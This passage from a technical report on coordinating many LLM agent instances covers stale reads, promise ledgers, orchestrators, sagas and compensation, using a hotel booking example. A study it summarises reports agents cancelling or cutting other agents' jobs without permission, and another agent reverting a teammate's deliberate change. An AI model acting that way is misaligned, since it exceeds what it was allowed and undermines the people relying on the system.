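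All ten workloads involved two agents and a planned conflict, so the results measure each method's overhead when conflicts are common, but not how often conflicts occur in ordinary work.

### Why Khan found lower costs

Khan measured the overhead of preventing stale decisions in three small teams: an editor and a reviewer sharing a document, a planner and an executor working in sequence, and a three-agent ticket-handling pipeline. In matched sessions, snapshot isolation increased the planner and executor's token use by about 8%. Locking raised the cost of the ticket pipeline by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but added almost nothing for the other two teams. Khan estimates that a system with locking costs at most 1.6 to 2.3 times as much as an unprotected one, depending on the model, and contrasts this with the tenfold penalty that people often assume.

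The number of conflicts explains much of the gap between these figures and CoAgent's. Khan ran another 155 matched sessions with GPT-4o mini, varying how often agents collided, and found that

extra tokens ≈ 108% × abort rate.

Each abort therefore means repeating roughly one piece of work. By this formula, an 8% overhead corresponds to an abort rate of about 7%. At a rate of 0.95, the formula predicts 103% more tokens, compared with the 83% that Lyu and colleagues measured for optimistic control. The two papers count aborts differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that each conflict added a similar amount of work in both papers and that their results differ mainly in how many conflicts occurred.

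Khan's agents read one or two named records, whereas agent B read the state of a whole cluster. A hotel instance that loads a week's availability and the full policy page is closer to agent B, unless the developer restricts what the ledger checks.

Some of Khan's savings may also come from dropping updates. In the editor and reviewer sessions, both protective methods dropped the reviewer's update every time. This takes less work than repeating the update, but a hotel can't drop a guest's request. In a further study, Khan found no delay distinguishable from ordinary variation in response times. However, Khan triggered aborts at preset rates of 5% and 20%, so the study doesn't show how long agents would wait for each other in a busy system.

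### What S-Bus prevents

S-Bus is a form of optimistic control. Its server logs which version of each record each agent has fetched. When an agent submits a change, the server compares those versions with the current ones and rejects the change if any are out of date. The agent then reads the new versions and tries again.

Khan first had four agents write to one shared record at the same time without such checks. In all 20 trials, some of their work was lost without an error message. In a larger test, four agents each made ten contributions to a shared record. S-Bus kept all 40, but only 10 survived when the last write in each round replaced the others. These totals follow from the design, and Khan presents them as a check that the software works. The running times are more informative. A typical run took 131 seconds with S-Bus and 38 seconds without it.

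That slowdown is larger than the ones Lyu and colleagues measured, because all four agents had to change the same record in every round. In another test, each agent had its own record and read the other three while they planned a data pipeline together. Without checks, 590 of 639 changes relied on an out-of-date record. With S-Bus, none of the 638 changes did, but the server rejected about 15 attempts per trial, nearly one for each of the 16 required changes.

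A record can keep every contribution and still contradict itself. When four agents edited one shared plan, a model acting as judge found contradictions in all 90 trials with S-Bus and in 77 of 90 without it. For example, one agent might set the share of equities at 65% and the next at 60%, and S-Bus would keep both. The hotel would have the same problem if two instances added "credit: $80" and "credit: $40" to a free-text note about Carla's air conditioning. The ledger still needs its rule of one credit per fault, because a check for stale reads doesn't detect that the second note contradicts the first.

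S-Bus also shows why the software has to record more than an instance's latest look-up. In 74% of cases where an agent mentioned a shared record, it hadn't fetched that record in the same step, and was often relying on text already in its context. A log of the whole session included 99.8% of the records that agents said they had used. But a human reviewer judged that 49% of the records agents listed had not affected their work, so asking an instance to list the facts behind its promise would produce a poor list.

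### Choosing what to check and when

The hotel's instances should reason without holding locks. When an instance is ready to make a promise, the ledger's conditional write should re-read and test only the facts that promise depends on. The 1/d limit then applies to a check lasting milliseconds, and changes to other records the instance read don't matter.

The developer should specify those facts for each type of promise. Before promising a $40 guest credit for a cold shower, an instance may have read the guest's booking, the rate sheet and the whole policy page. The promise rests on three conditions: the policy still sets the amount at $40, nobody has already given a credit for this fault, and the guest's total will stay within $100. The ledger should test

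current total + $40 ≤ $100

and should not require the total to be the same as before. If another instance has raised it from $10 to $20, the promise is still safe, but at $70 it isn't. Khan found the same pattern when agents had to assign priorities to tickets. Replacing a stale value with a fresh one changed 75% of the decisions, nearly always when the two values fell on opposite sides of a threshold.

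Broader checks are simpler to write, but they stop more valid work. In database tests by Zheng and colleagues, the broadest check rejected a write if anything in the system had changed, so it stopped every write that followed a harmless change. They also warn that checking a single record isn't enough when the action depends on other records or an outside service. If the manager's authorisation is stored in a different system from the ledger, it can change just after the check, so the hotel should move it into the ledger or use the ten-minute permissions described earlier.

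Software can't always test the relevant fact. If someone edits the policy page after the instance reads it, the version number shows that the page has changed, but not whether the edit fixed a typo or moved the cancellation deadline. The software can then show the instance the edited paragraph and ask for a new draft. This relies on the model's judgment, as CoAgent does, so any limit or deadline that can be written as a number belongs in the ledger.

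After a failed check, the instance should receive the new value and revise the affected promise without restarting the conversation. The hotel should also limit the number of retries. In a load test with 16 agents competing for one record, Khan found that about 86% of write attempts failed, so an agent needed 19 attempts for a 95% chance of success. For a record that busy, the ledger should queue the short checks.

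| Situation | What the hotel should do |
| --- | --- |
| The promise rests on a count, a cap or a permission | Test only those facts in the transaction that records the promise |
| The promise depends on the wording of a policy | Check the version, and have the instance redraft if the relevant text has changed |
| Nobody has specified which facts matter | Check everything the instance has read in the conversation, and accept more rejections |
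| The guest needs time to decide | Make a reservation with a deadline, and release any database lock at once |
| Many instances want the same record | Queue the short checks |
| An agent has a long task with reversible steps | Send notices of changes, and still test each promise before a guest sees it |
| Agents are preparing drafts | Give each agent a copy, and have a person approve the merged version |

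## How deployed multi-agent systems coordinate their instances

Most developers who run many agents rely on the coordination their tools already provide rather than first building a record of the agents' commitments. Most of those tools were designed for coding or research, where a clash between two agents breaks a file rather than leaving a guest without a room. The designs differ mainly in where the agents' decisions come together and whether anything there can reject one of them.

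### One orchestrator with subagents

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with an orchestrator, a lead agent that splits a job into parts, gives each part to a subagent and combines the results. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works this way. Its main agent edits files and runs commands itself, and sends subagents to search the code. Each subagent has its own context and returns only its findings.

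Suppose a couple asks the hotel to host a wedding with 40 guests. A lead agent could send one subagent to count free rooms, another to check the meeting room and a third to price the menu, and then make the couple an offer. If only the lead makes promises, it makes them one at a time, with the earlier ones in its context. This is close to serializability in a database, except that a model has to notice any conflict. The subagents' findings can also go out of date before the lead uses them.

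All information has to pass through the lead. If the first subagent learns that the lift is out of service, the one planning the catering won't know unless the lead tells it. Anthropic warns that important details often disappear after several such handoffs.

The bigger limitation for the hotel is that Anthropic's documentation describes subagents as working within a single session. Several hundred guests would have several hundred leads, with no more information about each other than Ana's and Ben's instances had. One lead couldn't serve all the guests either. If 300 guests each send a message every minute and a reply takes 2.8 seconds, the lead would need 14 minutes to answer each minute's messages.

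### The 2025 dispute over parallel agents

In 2025, two companies appeared to give opposite advice about running agents in parallel. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against it. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) records a discussion with Walden Yan, one of Cognition's founders, who gives the example of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. Two subagents both follow their instructions, but one builds a background that looks like a Mario game and the other draws a bird that belongs to a different game.

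Yan argues that an agent's actions carry implicit decisions, which conflict unless the other agents know about them. Giving every subagent the lead agent's full history helps, but two subagents working at the same time still can't see what the other is deciding. Yan therefore preferred having agents work one after another, each with a record of everything done so far. This record eventually outgrows the model's context, so Cognition trained a separate model to compress it.

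Instances that handle hotel bookings make implicit decisions too. An instance that promises a guest in room 304 a 2 pm checkout has also decided that nobody can clean the room before then. If another instance has promised the next guest the same room at noon, the two promises conflict, although neither mentions cleaning. A ledger can reveal the conflict only if it records when each room is occupied and how long cleaning takes.

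Anthropic based its case for parallel agents on its research feature, in which a lead agent sends several subagents to search at once. ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* (2025) reports that on Anthropic's internal tests, a multi-agent system using Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. However, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the gain may have come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work among agents.

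The two companies disagreed less than it seemed. Anthropic's subagents gathered information, and Yan had no objection to subagents that only read, though he warned that they can return contradictory findings. He objected to parallel agents making decisions that bind the others. For the hotel, this means that any number of instances can look things up in parallel, but they should not make promises that way.

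Both companies have since moderated their positions. In November 2026 Cognition launched Devin Bots, which divide a software project among several Devin agents and manage it for days or weeks (Shao, 2026, *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*). This contradicts Yan's argument less than it might seem to, since he had expected collaboration to improve as individual agents became more intelligent. Anthropic has become more specific about where parallel agents struggle. Its August 2026 report on its swarm experiments says that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools, with defined inputs and outputs, but stumble when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers.

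It is still unclear how often a team of agents is worth the money. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on a coding benchmark, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the scores differed significantly in only one of the four comparisons. Lin's *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) tested six multi-agent systems under matched conditions on ten benchmarks. At most one beat the single agent on average, and the other five trailed it by 2.6 to 11.3 points. Lin used GPT-4.1, which was already old, so the Vals AI result is the better guide to current systems. The hotel doesn't have this choice, because it needs many instances to serve many guests at once.

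### Teams with a shared task list

In an agent team, workers keep running after they finish a task. They claim new tasks from a shared queue and report when each is complete. If the queue gives each task to only one worker, two workers won't do the same task, but they can still do different tasks that conflict. For example, "Find Ana a room" and "Find Ben a room" are separate tasks, but both workers may choose the last available room. Anthropic warns of the same problem with files and databases, where teammates can unknowingly make incompatible changes.

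Messages between teammates help only if they arrive in time and the recipient acts on them. Larger systems often use a message bus, which delivers each announcement to every agent subscribed to its topic. In a hotel system, Ana's instance could announce that it has offered her the last room, but Ben's instance might already be writing its reply. According to Anthropic, the system can also fail silently if the bus drops or misroutes an event. A bus therefore provides eventual consistency at best, and only if it delivers every message.

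Mieczkowski and colleagues measured how much worse teams of agents do when they organise themselves. They gave teams of one to five agents a job divided into 20 programming subtasks. The job was to build a mathematics library, analyse data or produce a drawing. In the most parallel version, 18 of the subtasks were independent, while in the most serial, 16 depended on one another. The teams ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. In one experiment the researchers assigned the subtasks beforehand, and in the other the agents chose their own while messaging each other.

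Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, limits how much faster a team can be. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, s workers can speed it up by a factor of at most

1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Five agents can therefore be up to 3.6 times as fast as one when p is 0.9, but only 1.2 times as fast when p is 0.2. The teams with assigned subtasks broadly followed this pattern, though GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of the limit on the most parallel jobs. Teams that organised themselves did much worse.

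| Median result | Subtasks assigned beforehand | Subtasks chosen by the agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Extra wait for the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical self-organised team was slower than a single agent. Its members edited the same file at the same time, overwrote files that teammates had finished, and started on functions before the code those functions depended on existed. They also spent whole rounds discussing what to do next. Their one advantage was that a fast agent could pick up work that would otherwise have waited for a slow one.

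The teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues call centralised were coordinated entirely by assigning subtasks before the job started, with no leader directing them during it. The hotel can likewise divide its rooms between London and Singapore in advance, even though it can't assign guests' requests until it knows what they are. The experiment suggests that this will work better than having instances negotiate over each room, although its tasks were all in programming and had dependencies that the researchers had specified.

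### Separate worktrees and migration 267

Developers who give each coding agent its own copy of the files often use Git worktrees, which are folders that share one repository but each have a different branch checked out. Each agent can't see what the others have changed until somebody merges the branches.

*Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes two Claude Code instances in separate worktrees that each needed to write a migration, a numbered file that changes the structure of a database. Migrations run in order, so an agent normally finds the highest existing number and adds one. Both instances created migration 267, with the same filename but different contents, and the second silently overwrote the first.

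Meiklejohn, a longtime distributed systems researcher, calls this a lost update, the kind of problem conflict-free replicated data types were invented to solve. Such a data type would have kept both files, but both migrations would still have been numbered 267. Sequential numbering is one of the rules that failed the test by Bailis and colleagues. The agents could instead have named their files by date and time, adding a random suffix to distinguish files created in the same second. Or they could have used temporary names, with each file getting its final number when its branch merged, since branches merge one at a time.

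Git doesn't usually lose a file this way, because an ordinary merge reports a conflict when two branches add different files under one name. The overwriting probably happened outside a merge, or when an agent resolved the conflict by keeping its own version. Slightly different names could have been worse, since Git would have merged "267_add_rooms" and "267_add_credits" without a conflict and left the migration tool to deal with the duplicate number. Unique numbers wouldn't prevent every clash, since one migration might rename a column that the other uses. To catch that, developers have to run the tests on the merged code, not just on each branch.

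Another of Meiklejohn's agents "fixed" a bug by reverting a change that a different agent had made on purpose. A merge can't catch this because the text is consistent and only the reason for the change is missing. At the hotel, an instance might find an $80 guest credit for Carla's air conditioning, see that the policy amount is $40, and reduce the credit without knowing that the manager had approved it. The ledger should therefore record who approved each exception and reject changes to the exception by instances without that authority.

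Isolation followed by review can work on a large scale when the output is code. InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026) reports a talk by OpenAI's Brian Yang about building ChatGPT's advertising product with coding agents and no human-written code. The agents worked in sandboxes, and the team used layers of tests and reviewed proposed changes in batches. The hotel's chats have no review stage because a guest reads each promise as soon as the software sends it. Worktrees would suit new policy pages that the manager will approve before any instance uses them.

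### Shared state and merge functions

Agents can also coordinate without a leader by reading and writing one common store. Anthropic suggests this for research, where one agent's discovery may be immediately useful to another. If one agent stops, the others can carry on. The risks are duplicated work and loops in which two agents keep responding to each other's notes and never finish. Anthropic mentions locking, versioning and partitioning as known ways to handle simultaneous writes. Whether a system uses any of them depends on its store, so the term "shared state" alone doesn't specify what the system guarantees when agents write at the same time.

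Meiklejohn found the same omission in MetaGPT, a research framework in which agents with different roles publish their work to a shared pool of messages. Each agent can see what the others have produced, but not whether its copy of a document is out of date or whether another agent is about to change that document.

LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, handles part of this problem with merge functions, which it calls reducers. A developer describes an agent as a graph of steps that share a set of named values. Steps that run in parallel start from the same values, and LangGraph applies their updates together once all of them finish. If two steps update the same value, its reducer combines the updates, for instance by joining two lists. LangGraph raises an error if the value has no reducer.

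Suppose two parallel steps both read that one room is free, and one offers it to Ana while the other offers it to Ben. The result depends on the reducer:

| Value and reducer | Result | Does it reveal the problem? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free rooms, no reducer | An error | Yes |
| Free rooms, keep the lower figure | 0 | No |
| Free rooms, add up the changes | −1 | Yes |
| List of offers, join the lists | Ana and Ben | Only if something checks the list against the stock |

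A reducer can't prevent the double offer, because it runs after both steps have decided. If the steps only draft offers and a later step sends them, the later step can drop one, but only within a single run of the graph. Ana's and Ben's chats would normally be separate conversations with separate values, so no reducer would combine their offers. Anything both chats need has to be in a database or another store outside the conversation, and the hotel then depends on that store's guarantees.

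Reducers do suit information that can only accumulate, such as a list of Ana's preferences.

### Durable execution

A durable execution engine, such as Temporal, lets a long task survive crashes. It saves the result of each step. After a crash, it reruns the program from the start, using the saved results instead of repeating finished steps, so the program soon reaches the point where it stopped. This helps an agent that has promised to email Ben by ten, because the conversation may have ended long before then.

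The engine can also crash after a step charges Ana's card but before saving the result. It will then repeat the step, so outside actions still need idempotency keys.

The engine also preserves stale reads. For example, an instance looks up availability at 20:01 and the engine saves the answer, "1". If the server crashes and recovers at 20:40, the program resumes with the saved "1", even if the hotel sold the room at 20:10. The engine is designed to reuse saved answers, so the developer has to make the check and the reservation a single new step in the ledger.

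Temporal also prevents two workflows with the same identifier from running at once. The hotel can use this to make one workflow responsible for each guest, for example by sending all of Carla's guest credits through a workflow named after her guest number. The workflow has to finish one request before it starts the next, or two requests could both pass the check before either updates the total.

### One agent for each user

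Most of these designs assume that the agents share a goal. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen studied what happens when each agent works for a different person and they all need the same resource. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated environments and tested up to five models in each. In every scenario, they compared a team of separate agents with a single coordinator that received all the users' requests in one context.

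In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run more jobs overnight than the computing budget allowed. In the second, four developers' agents tried to get their code changes into a release before a deadline. The third was a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving and rebooking a routine one. In the fourth, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user had made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish.

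| Environment | Teams that could send messages (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | One coordinator (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | What helped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Release queue, share of the best possible value | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% | A stated order of priority, and dropping the last change |
| Clinic, patients handled successfully | 70.5%, 65.3% | 84.3%, 74.2% | Firm instructions on when and how to book |
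| Group orders, request honoured | About half the coordinator's rate | | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

With the computing budget, larger teams tended to stall. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Adding a lead that ranked jobs by value helped teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator, but not the largest teams. In the release queue, agents that were told the order of priority did about as well without a lead, so it seems teams there needed an agreed ranking rather than a lead.

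The clinic most resembles a hotel because each caller had a separate agent and all the agents shared one calendar. When a patient's details arrived across several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. Missing information explains only some of the failures. In 57% of the Opus 5 teams' failures with these patients, the agent that last dealt with the patient had all the relevant facts but still didn't make the booking. Agents tended to offer a later date or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine appointment, and a ledger can't correct this because it only blocks wrong promises.

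Clear instructions fixed most of this. The researchers told agents to give urgent patients a same-day appointment, to act on information that came from a relative, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than either coordinator's, but the coordinators didn't receive the new instructions.

For four of the five models, clinic teams without messaging did at least as well as teams with it. The teams without messaging still shared the calendar and the patients' notes. This suggests that a good shared record may be worth more to the hotel than a way for instances to message each other.

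The group orders show why messages are a weak safeguard. The request reached the agent that placed the order in 94–99% of runs, but it was in that agent's context when it placed the order in only 47–67%. The rest of the time, the message was still unread. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders unchanged, 45.5% of the Opus 5 runs and 30.3% of the Sonnet 5 runs honoured the request. Allowing only a lead agent to check out made almost no difference. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the figures to 73.1% and 62.3%.

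The hotel could copy this rule by having the ledger reject promises from any instance with unread notices. It would still need to check the facts itself, because agents that had read the request ignored it in roughly a third to nearly half of runs.

The hotel's instances all speak for one organisation, so they have less reason to compete than these agents did. But each one tries to help a single guest, so they may still compete to a lesser degree. The coordinator's advantage also came from having every request in one context, and the hotel can't put 300 live conversations into one context. It can still send every promise through one piece of software, because each check takes only milliseconds.

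### What A2A leaves to applications

Agents that belong to different organisations need a common way to communicate. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets an agent publish a description of its skills, exchange messages with other agents and report a task's status, such as in progress, waiting for more input, completed or failed. The agents don't have to reveal their instructions, memory or tools.

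A2A standardises how agents communicate, but it doesn't define what they commit to. Suppose the airline's agent opens a task asking the hotel for 120 rooms, and the task's status changes to "completed". The airline then knows that the hotel's agent has finished, but whether the hotel has reserved the rooms, sent a quotation or only answered a question depends on what the two companies agreed the task would mean. The protocol also doesn't track how many rooms are available, so two airlines can open separate tasks and receive offers for the same rooms. Each organisation still needs a ledger for its agent, and the parties need rules like those of Eberhardt and Habiba for when an acceptance binds them.

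### Customer-service instances sharing an ordinary database

Yan thought that a system made of many parts should still feel to its users like "one continuous decision maker". Hotel guests expect this too, and instances that never communicate can provide it as long as they all use the same database. A typical customer-service agent has tools for looking up a booking, changing it or issuing a refund, and each tool reads from or writes to the company's existing systems.

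How the developer divides work between these tools can matter more than the choice of database. If one tool returns the number of free rooms and another creates a booking without checking, the count can change between the calls. A single "hold room" tool can check availability and book the room in one conditional write. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, handles this safely even at its default setting, read committed. If two instances try to take the last room at the same time, the second write waits for the first to finish, then PostgreSQL checks the condition again and finds no room.

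That default still allows lost updates and write skew. For guest credits, the developer has to either keep one total per guest and update it with a conditional write, or run the transaction at the serializable isolation level and retry when the database aborts it.

Many companies also keep bookings, payments and customer messages in different systems, and a transaction in one doesn't cover the others. No transaction covers a promise that an instance types into the chat without calling a tool.

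The table compares these designs. A hotel can combine them, for example by using an orchestrator for weddings and a durable workflow for follow-up emails, with both writing to the same ledger.

| Design | What it guarantees | What it leaves unguarded | Suitable promises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orchestrator, with read-only subagents | One sequence of decisions within a session | Two sessions promise the same room | A package for one group, once the ledger has accepted it |
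| Agent team with a task queue | One worker per task, if the queue enforces it | Different tasks use the same stock | Internal work that no guest relies on yet |
| Message bus | Eventual delivery, if it loses nothing | An instance acts before it reads a message | None by itself; useful for notices of changes |
| Worktrees merged later | Isolation until the merge, which flags overlapping edits | Changes merge cleanly but contradict each other | None until somebody has tested and approved the merged version |
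| Shared state with merge functions | Parallel updates in one run combine in a defined way | Other conversations, and limits on a total | Passing on preferences and notes |
| Durable execution | A task resumes after a crash, with one running workflow per identifier | Saved look-ups go stale, and repeated steps act twice without a key | "We'll email you by ten", and credits handled by one workflow per guest |
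| A2A between organisations | A common format for messages and task status | Two partners receive offers for the same rooms | Enquiries and quotations; binding deals only through each side's ledger |
| Many instances over a transactional database | The database's isolation level, plus any conditions built into the writes | Promises made in chat without a tool call | Rooms, credits and sole use, if one tool both checks and records |

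## Correcting or withdrawing promises that conflict

Even a hotel that records promises before sending them will sometimes make two that conflict. A travel website may sell a room without reserving it in the ledger, an instance may type an offer without calling the tool, or a pipe may burst in a room a guest has already paid for.

The hotel can resolve many conflicts without withdrawing a promise. For example, the $100 cap is the hotel's own rule, so the hotel can exceed it and keep both promises.

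| Conflict | Can the hotel keep both promises? | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two $60 guest credits for one guest | Yes | Pay $120 and accept the $20 overrun |
| Carla hears $80 and $40 for the same fault | Yes, by paying the higher amount | Pay $80 and correct the record |
| An instance promises a waiver without permission | Yes | Honour it, and stop any further waivers |
| Ana and Ben both have a promise of the last room | No | Find one of them a room elsewhere |
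| The law firm has sole use, and the software company has the lunch hour | No | Move the software company, which can use any room |

In the last two rows the hotel has to break a promise, and the repair may involve several systems and people outside the hotel.

### Sagas

Suppose Ana buys a room and an airport pickup as a package. The ledger, the payment company and the taxi firm have separate systems, so no single transaction covers all three. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for long tasks like this. A saga splits the task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ that commit one at a time, and pairs each step Tᵢ with a compensation Cᵢ, an action that offsets it. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁ to offset the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

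| Order | Action | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | T₁: reserve the room | Free rooms go from 1 to 0 |
| 2 | T₂: charge Ana $150 | The payment succeeds |
| 3 | T₃: book the pickup | Fails, because no driver is free |
| 4 | C₂: refund $150 | Ana gets her money back |
| 5 | C₁: release the room | Free rooms go from 0 to 1 |

The reverse order, refunding Ana before releasing her room, protects her. If the hotel released the room first and the refund then failed, Ben could have the room while the hotel still had Ana's money.

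Other instances see each step of a saga as soon as it commits, even though the saga is unfinished. Between the first and last rows, Ben's instance therefore finds no free room and turns him away. C₁ puts the room back on sale, but Ben may have gone by then. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that when several agents' actions interleave, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

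Compensations also have to allow for later changes. Suppose two rooms were free before Ana's booking, and Ben has since taken the other one. C₁ should add one room to the current count, which gives the correct figure of 1. Restoring the old figure of 2 would put Ben's room back on sale. Helland and Campbell describe databases that, for this reason, log an operation such as "subtracted $10" and cancel it by adding $10.

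### Why a message has no inverse

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full. Whoever is undoing the action must be able to write the state back without anyone else's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the change.

A refund fails the second requirement because it depends on the payment company. A promise that Ben has read fails the third, even if the hotel deletes the message from his chat window. Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes, R0 to R4, and put any action meant to deliver content to outsiders in R4, the least reversible. Of the 536 tools in their draft register, they placed 203 outside R0, including 115 in R4. These labels are judgments. A reviewer, also a co-author, matched the register on only half of 148 ratings and usually chose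 a higher class when the two differed.

Refunding Ben's payment may not cover what he lost by relying on the promise. Suppose he turned down a $140 room across the street at 20:10, and by 20:30 the only room left in town costs $220. He is $80 worse off even after the refund. The hotel can pay him the $80 if it finds out about the loss, but if the town is full, no payment will get him a room tonight.

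Rolling back the agent doesn't help either. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which developers can always cut back to an earlier point, from its effects on the world, which they can only partly reverse. If the hotel removed the promise from the instance's context, the next reply might deny an offer that Ben can still read. Researchers have paid little attention even to the reversible part. In their survey of persistent agents, Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability.

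### Compensation for language-model agents

Traditional sagas are designed for steps that a programmer knows in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. The software therefore has to identify what the agent did before it can select what to undo.

In *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), a model plans the task and generates a workflow in which every step has a compensating action to undo it. The system keeps three records outside the model's context: the data, a log of actions and the reasons for them, and a graph of which actions depend on which. If a flight booking fails, the graph shows which hotel and train bookings relied on it. Separate validation agents, each with a short context, check the plan against the constraints.

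The tests, run in March 2025, covered four planning problems. In one, wedding guests needed collecting from an airport, and an accident at 1:00 pm tripled travel times. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver, Pat, leaving for the airport at 1:05, even though Pat had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original schedule. A log that the model can't rewrite guards against this error. A hotel instance that made the same mistake might refund Ana twice or forget that it had already emailed her. The tests were case studies, so they provide no success rates, and the models are now old.

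Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, leave the agent's own method alone and add a safety net around its tools. RAC works as follows:

1. It logs every tool call and its result.
2. If a call fails for a temporary reason, RAC tries it again.
3. If that doesn't work, it asks a model for an alternative tool.
4. If no alternative works, ordinary software goes through the log and compensates for every completed action, undoing dependent actions first.
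5. It adds a report of what happened to the agent's context, and the agent continues from there.

Developers can specify which tool reverses which, for example "cancel flight" for "book flight", or let a model work out the pairs. The researchers compared RAC with SagaLLM and with two ordinary agents, one of them instructed to recover from failures. They added three tasks with failures that the task description didn't mention, and ran each three times on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

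| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent told to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A machine fails temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine fails permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The last task is closest to Ana's package, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings after the third fails. Every method failed this task in all three runs with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. Three runs are too few to show that the stronger model was worse, but they suggest that better reasoning alone doesn't make recovery reliable.

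RAC's advantage over SagaLLM is clearer in time and token use, where Perera and colleagues report that it was 1.5 to 8 times better on harder problems. SagaLLM replans when something unexpected happens, and in one test without limits it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before giving up. The comparison is imperfect because the published SagaLLM code failed to run and Perera and colleagues had to repair it.

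If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. The researchers chose this default because an error for every action without an inverse would stop agents from doing harmless things such as printing text. The default is a weakness for promises, because a tool that sends Ben a message has no inverse either, so RAC would treat the message as harmless and report a clean rollback. Waghmare and Sufi use the opposite default, under which an unrecognised action counts as R4 and needs approval. The hotel should use that default for anything a guest can read.

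The hotel also shouldn't roll back a whole package automatically. Ana may well want the room without the pickup, so the instance should ask her before it cancels anything.

### Memories, guesses and apologies

Helland and Campbell argue that businesses should plan for some broken promises rather than try to prevent them all. They divide computing into memories, guesses and apologies. A replica's memory is the set of events it has recorded so far. Any action based on that memory is a guess, since news of another replica's actions may not have arrived yet. When the replicas exchange records and find a conflict, the business apologises. They advise sending each conflict to a person first, and writing software for the common cases only if having people handle them becomes too expensive.

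Apologies are unavoidable even with perfect coordination. In their example, a warehouse promises its only copy of a book to a customer, and then a forklift runs over it. The hotel's burst pipe is the same kind of accident. Because the hotel needs a way to apologise for accidents anyway, it can use the same process when two instances make conflicting promises.

They would also take more care when more is at stake. A bank might clear a cheque for less than $10,000 using one replica's records, but check larger ones with all the replicas. A bookseller can promise a Harry Potter novel from a local estimate of stock, but needs strict coordination to sell a Gutenberg Bible. Similarly, the hotel can promise standard rooms from a local estimate, but needs strict coordination to promise its meeting room.

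The argument for guessing depends on coordination being too slow, but checking the ledger adds very little to the time a chat agent takes to reply. Guessing therefore makes sense for the hotel mainly when it can't coordinate, such as during a network partition.

### When apologies cost less than lost sales

Suppose the link between London and Singapore fails for half an hour. Requests for rooms arrive at random, averaging 1.5 at each site during the outage. As before, a sale earns $100 and an oversold room costs $300. The hotel can refuse all sales until the link returns, let each site sell until its own copy of the ledger shows no rooms left, or give each site a fixed allowance of half the rooms.

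With four rooms free, selling without limits fills 2.68 rooms on average and oversells 0.27, so the expected result is

2.68 × $100 − 0.27 × $300 ≈ $187.

Allowances of two rooms each never oversell but fill only 2.44 rooms, which earns $244.

| Rooms free when the link fails | Refuse all sales | Sell and apologise | Fixed allowances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $0 | −$31 | $155 |
| 4 | $0 | $187 | $244 |
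| 6 | $0 | $280 | $282 |
| 8 | $0 | $298 | $295 |

If the hotel's only alternative is to refuse, apologising is more profitable when four or more rooms are free. Allowances are better than apologising when rooms are scarce, but with eight free, the hotel would lose slightly more from turning away business under allowances than from apologising. Allowances become better again at eight rooms if an oversold room costs more than about $800.

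These averages don't show which guests are harmed. The hotel shouldn't rely on apologies when a guest could lose something money can't replace, such as an accessible room they need or the last bed in town on a winter night. *Principles for Inconsistency* (2009) gives more extreme cases: nobody can apologise for firing a missile, and air traffic systems leave no time to correct a mistake. Apologies are also unsuitable for a mistake that hundreds of instances could repeat before anyone notices, because the calculation assumes that overselling stays occasional.

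### Contracts with a price for withdrawal

An apology is easier to settle if both sides agreed its price beforehand, as they do in Sandholm and Lesser's leveled commitment contracts.

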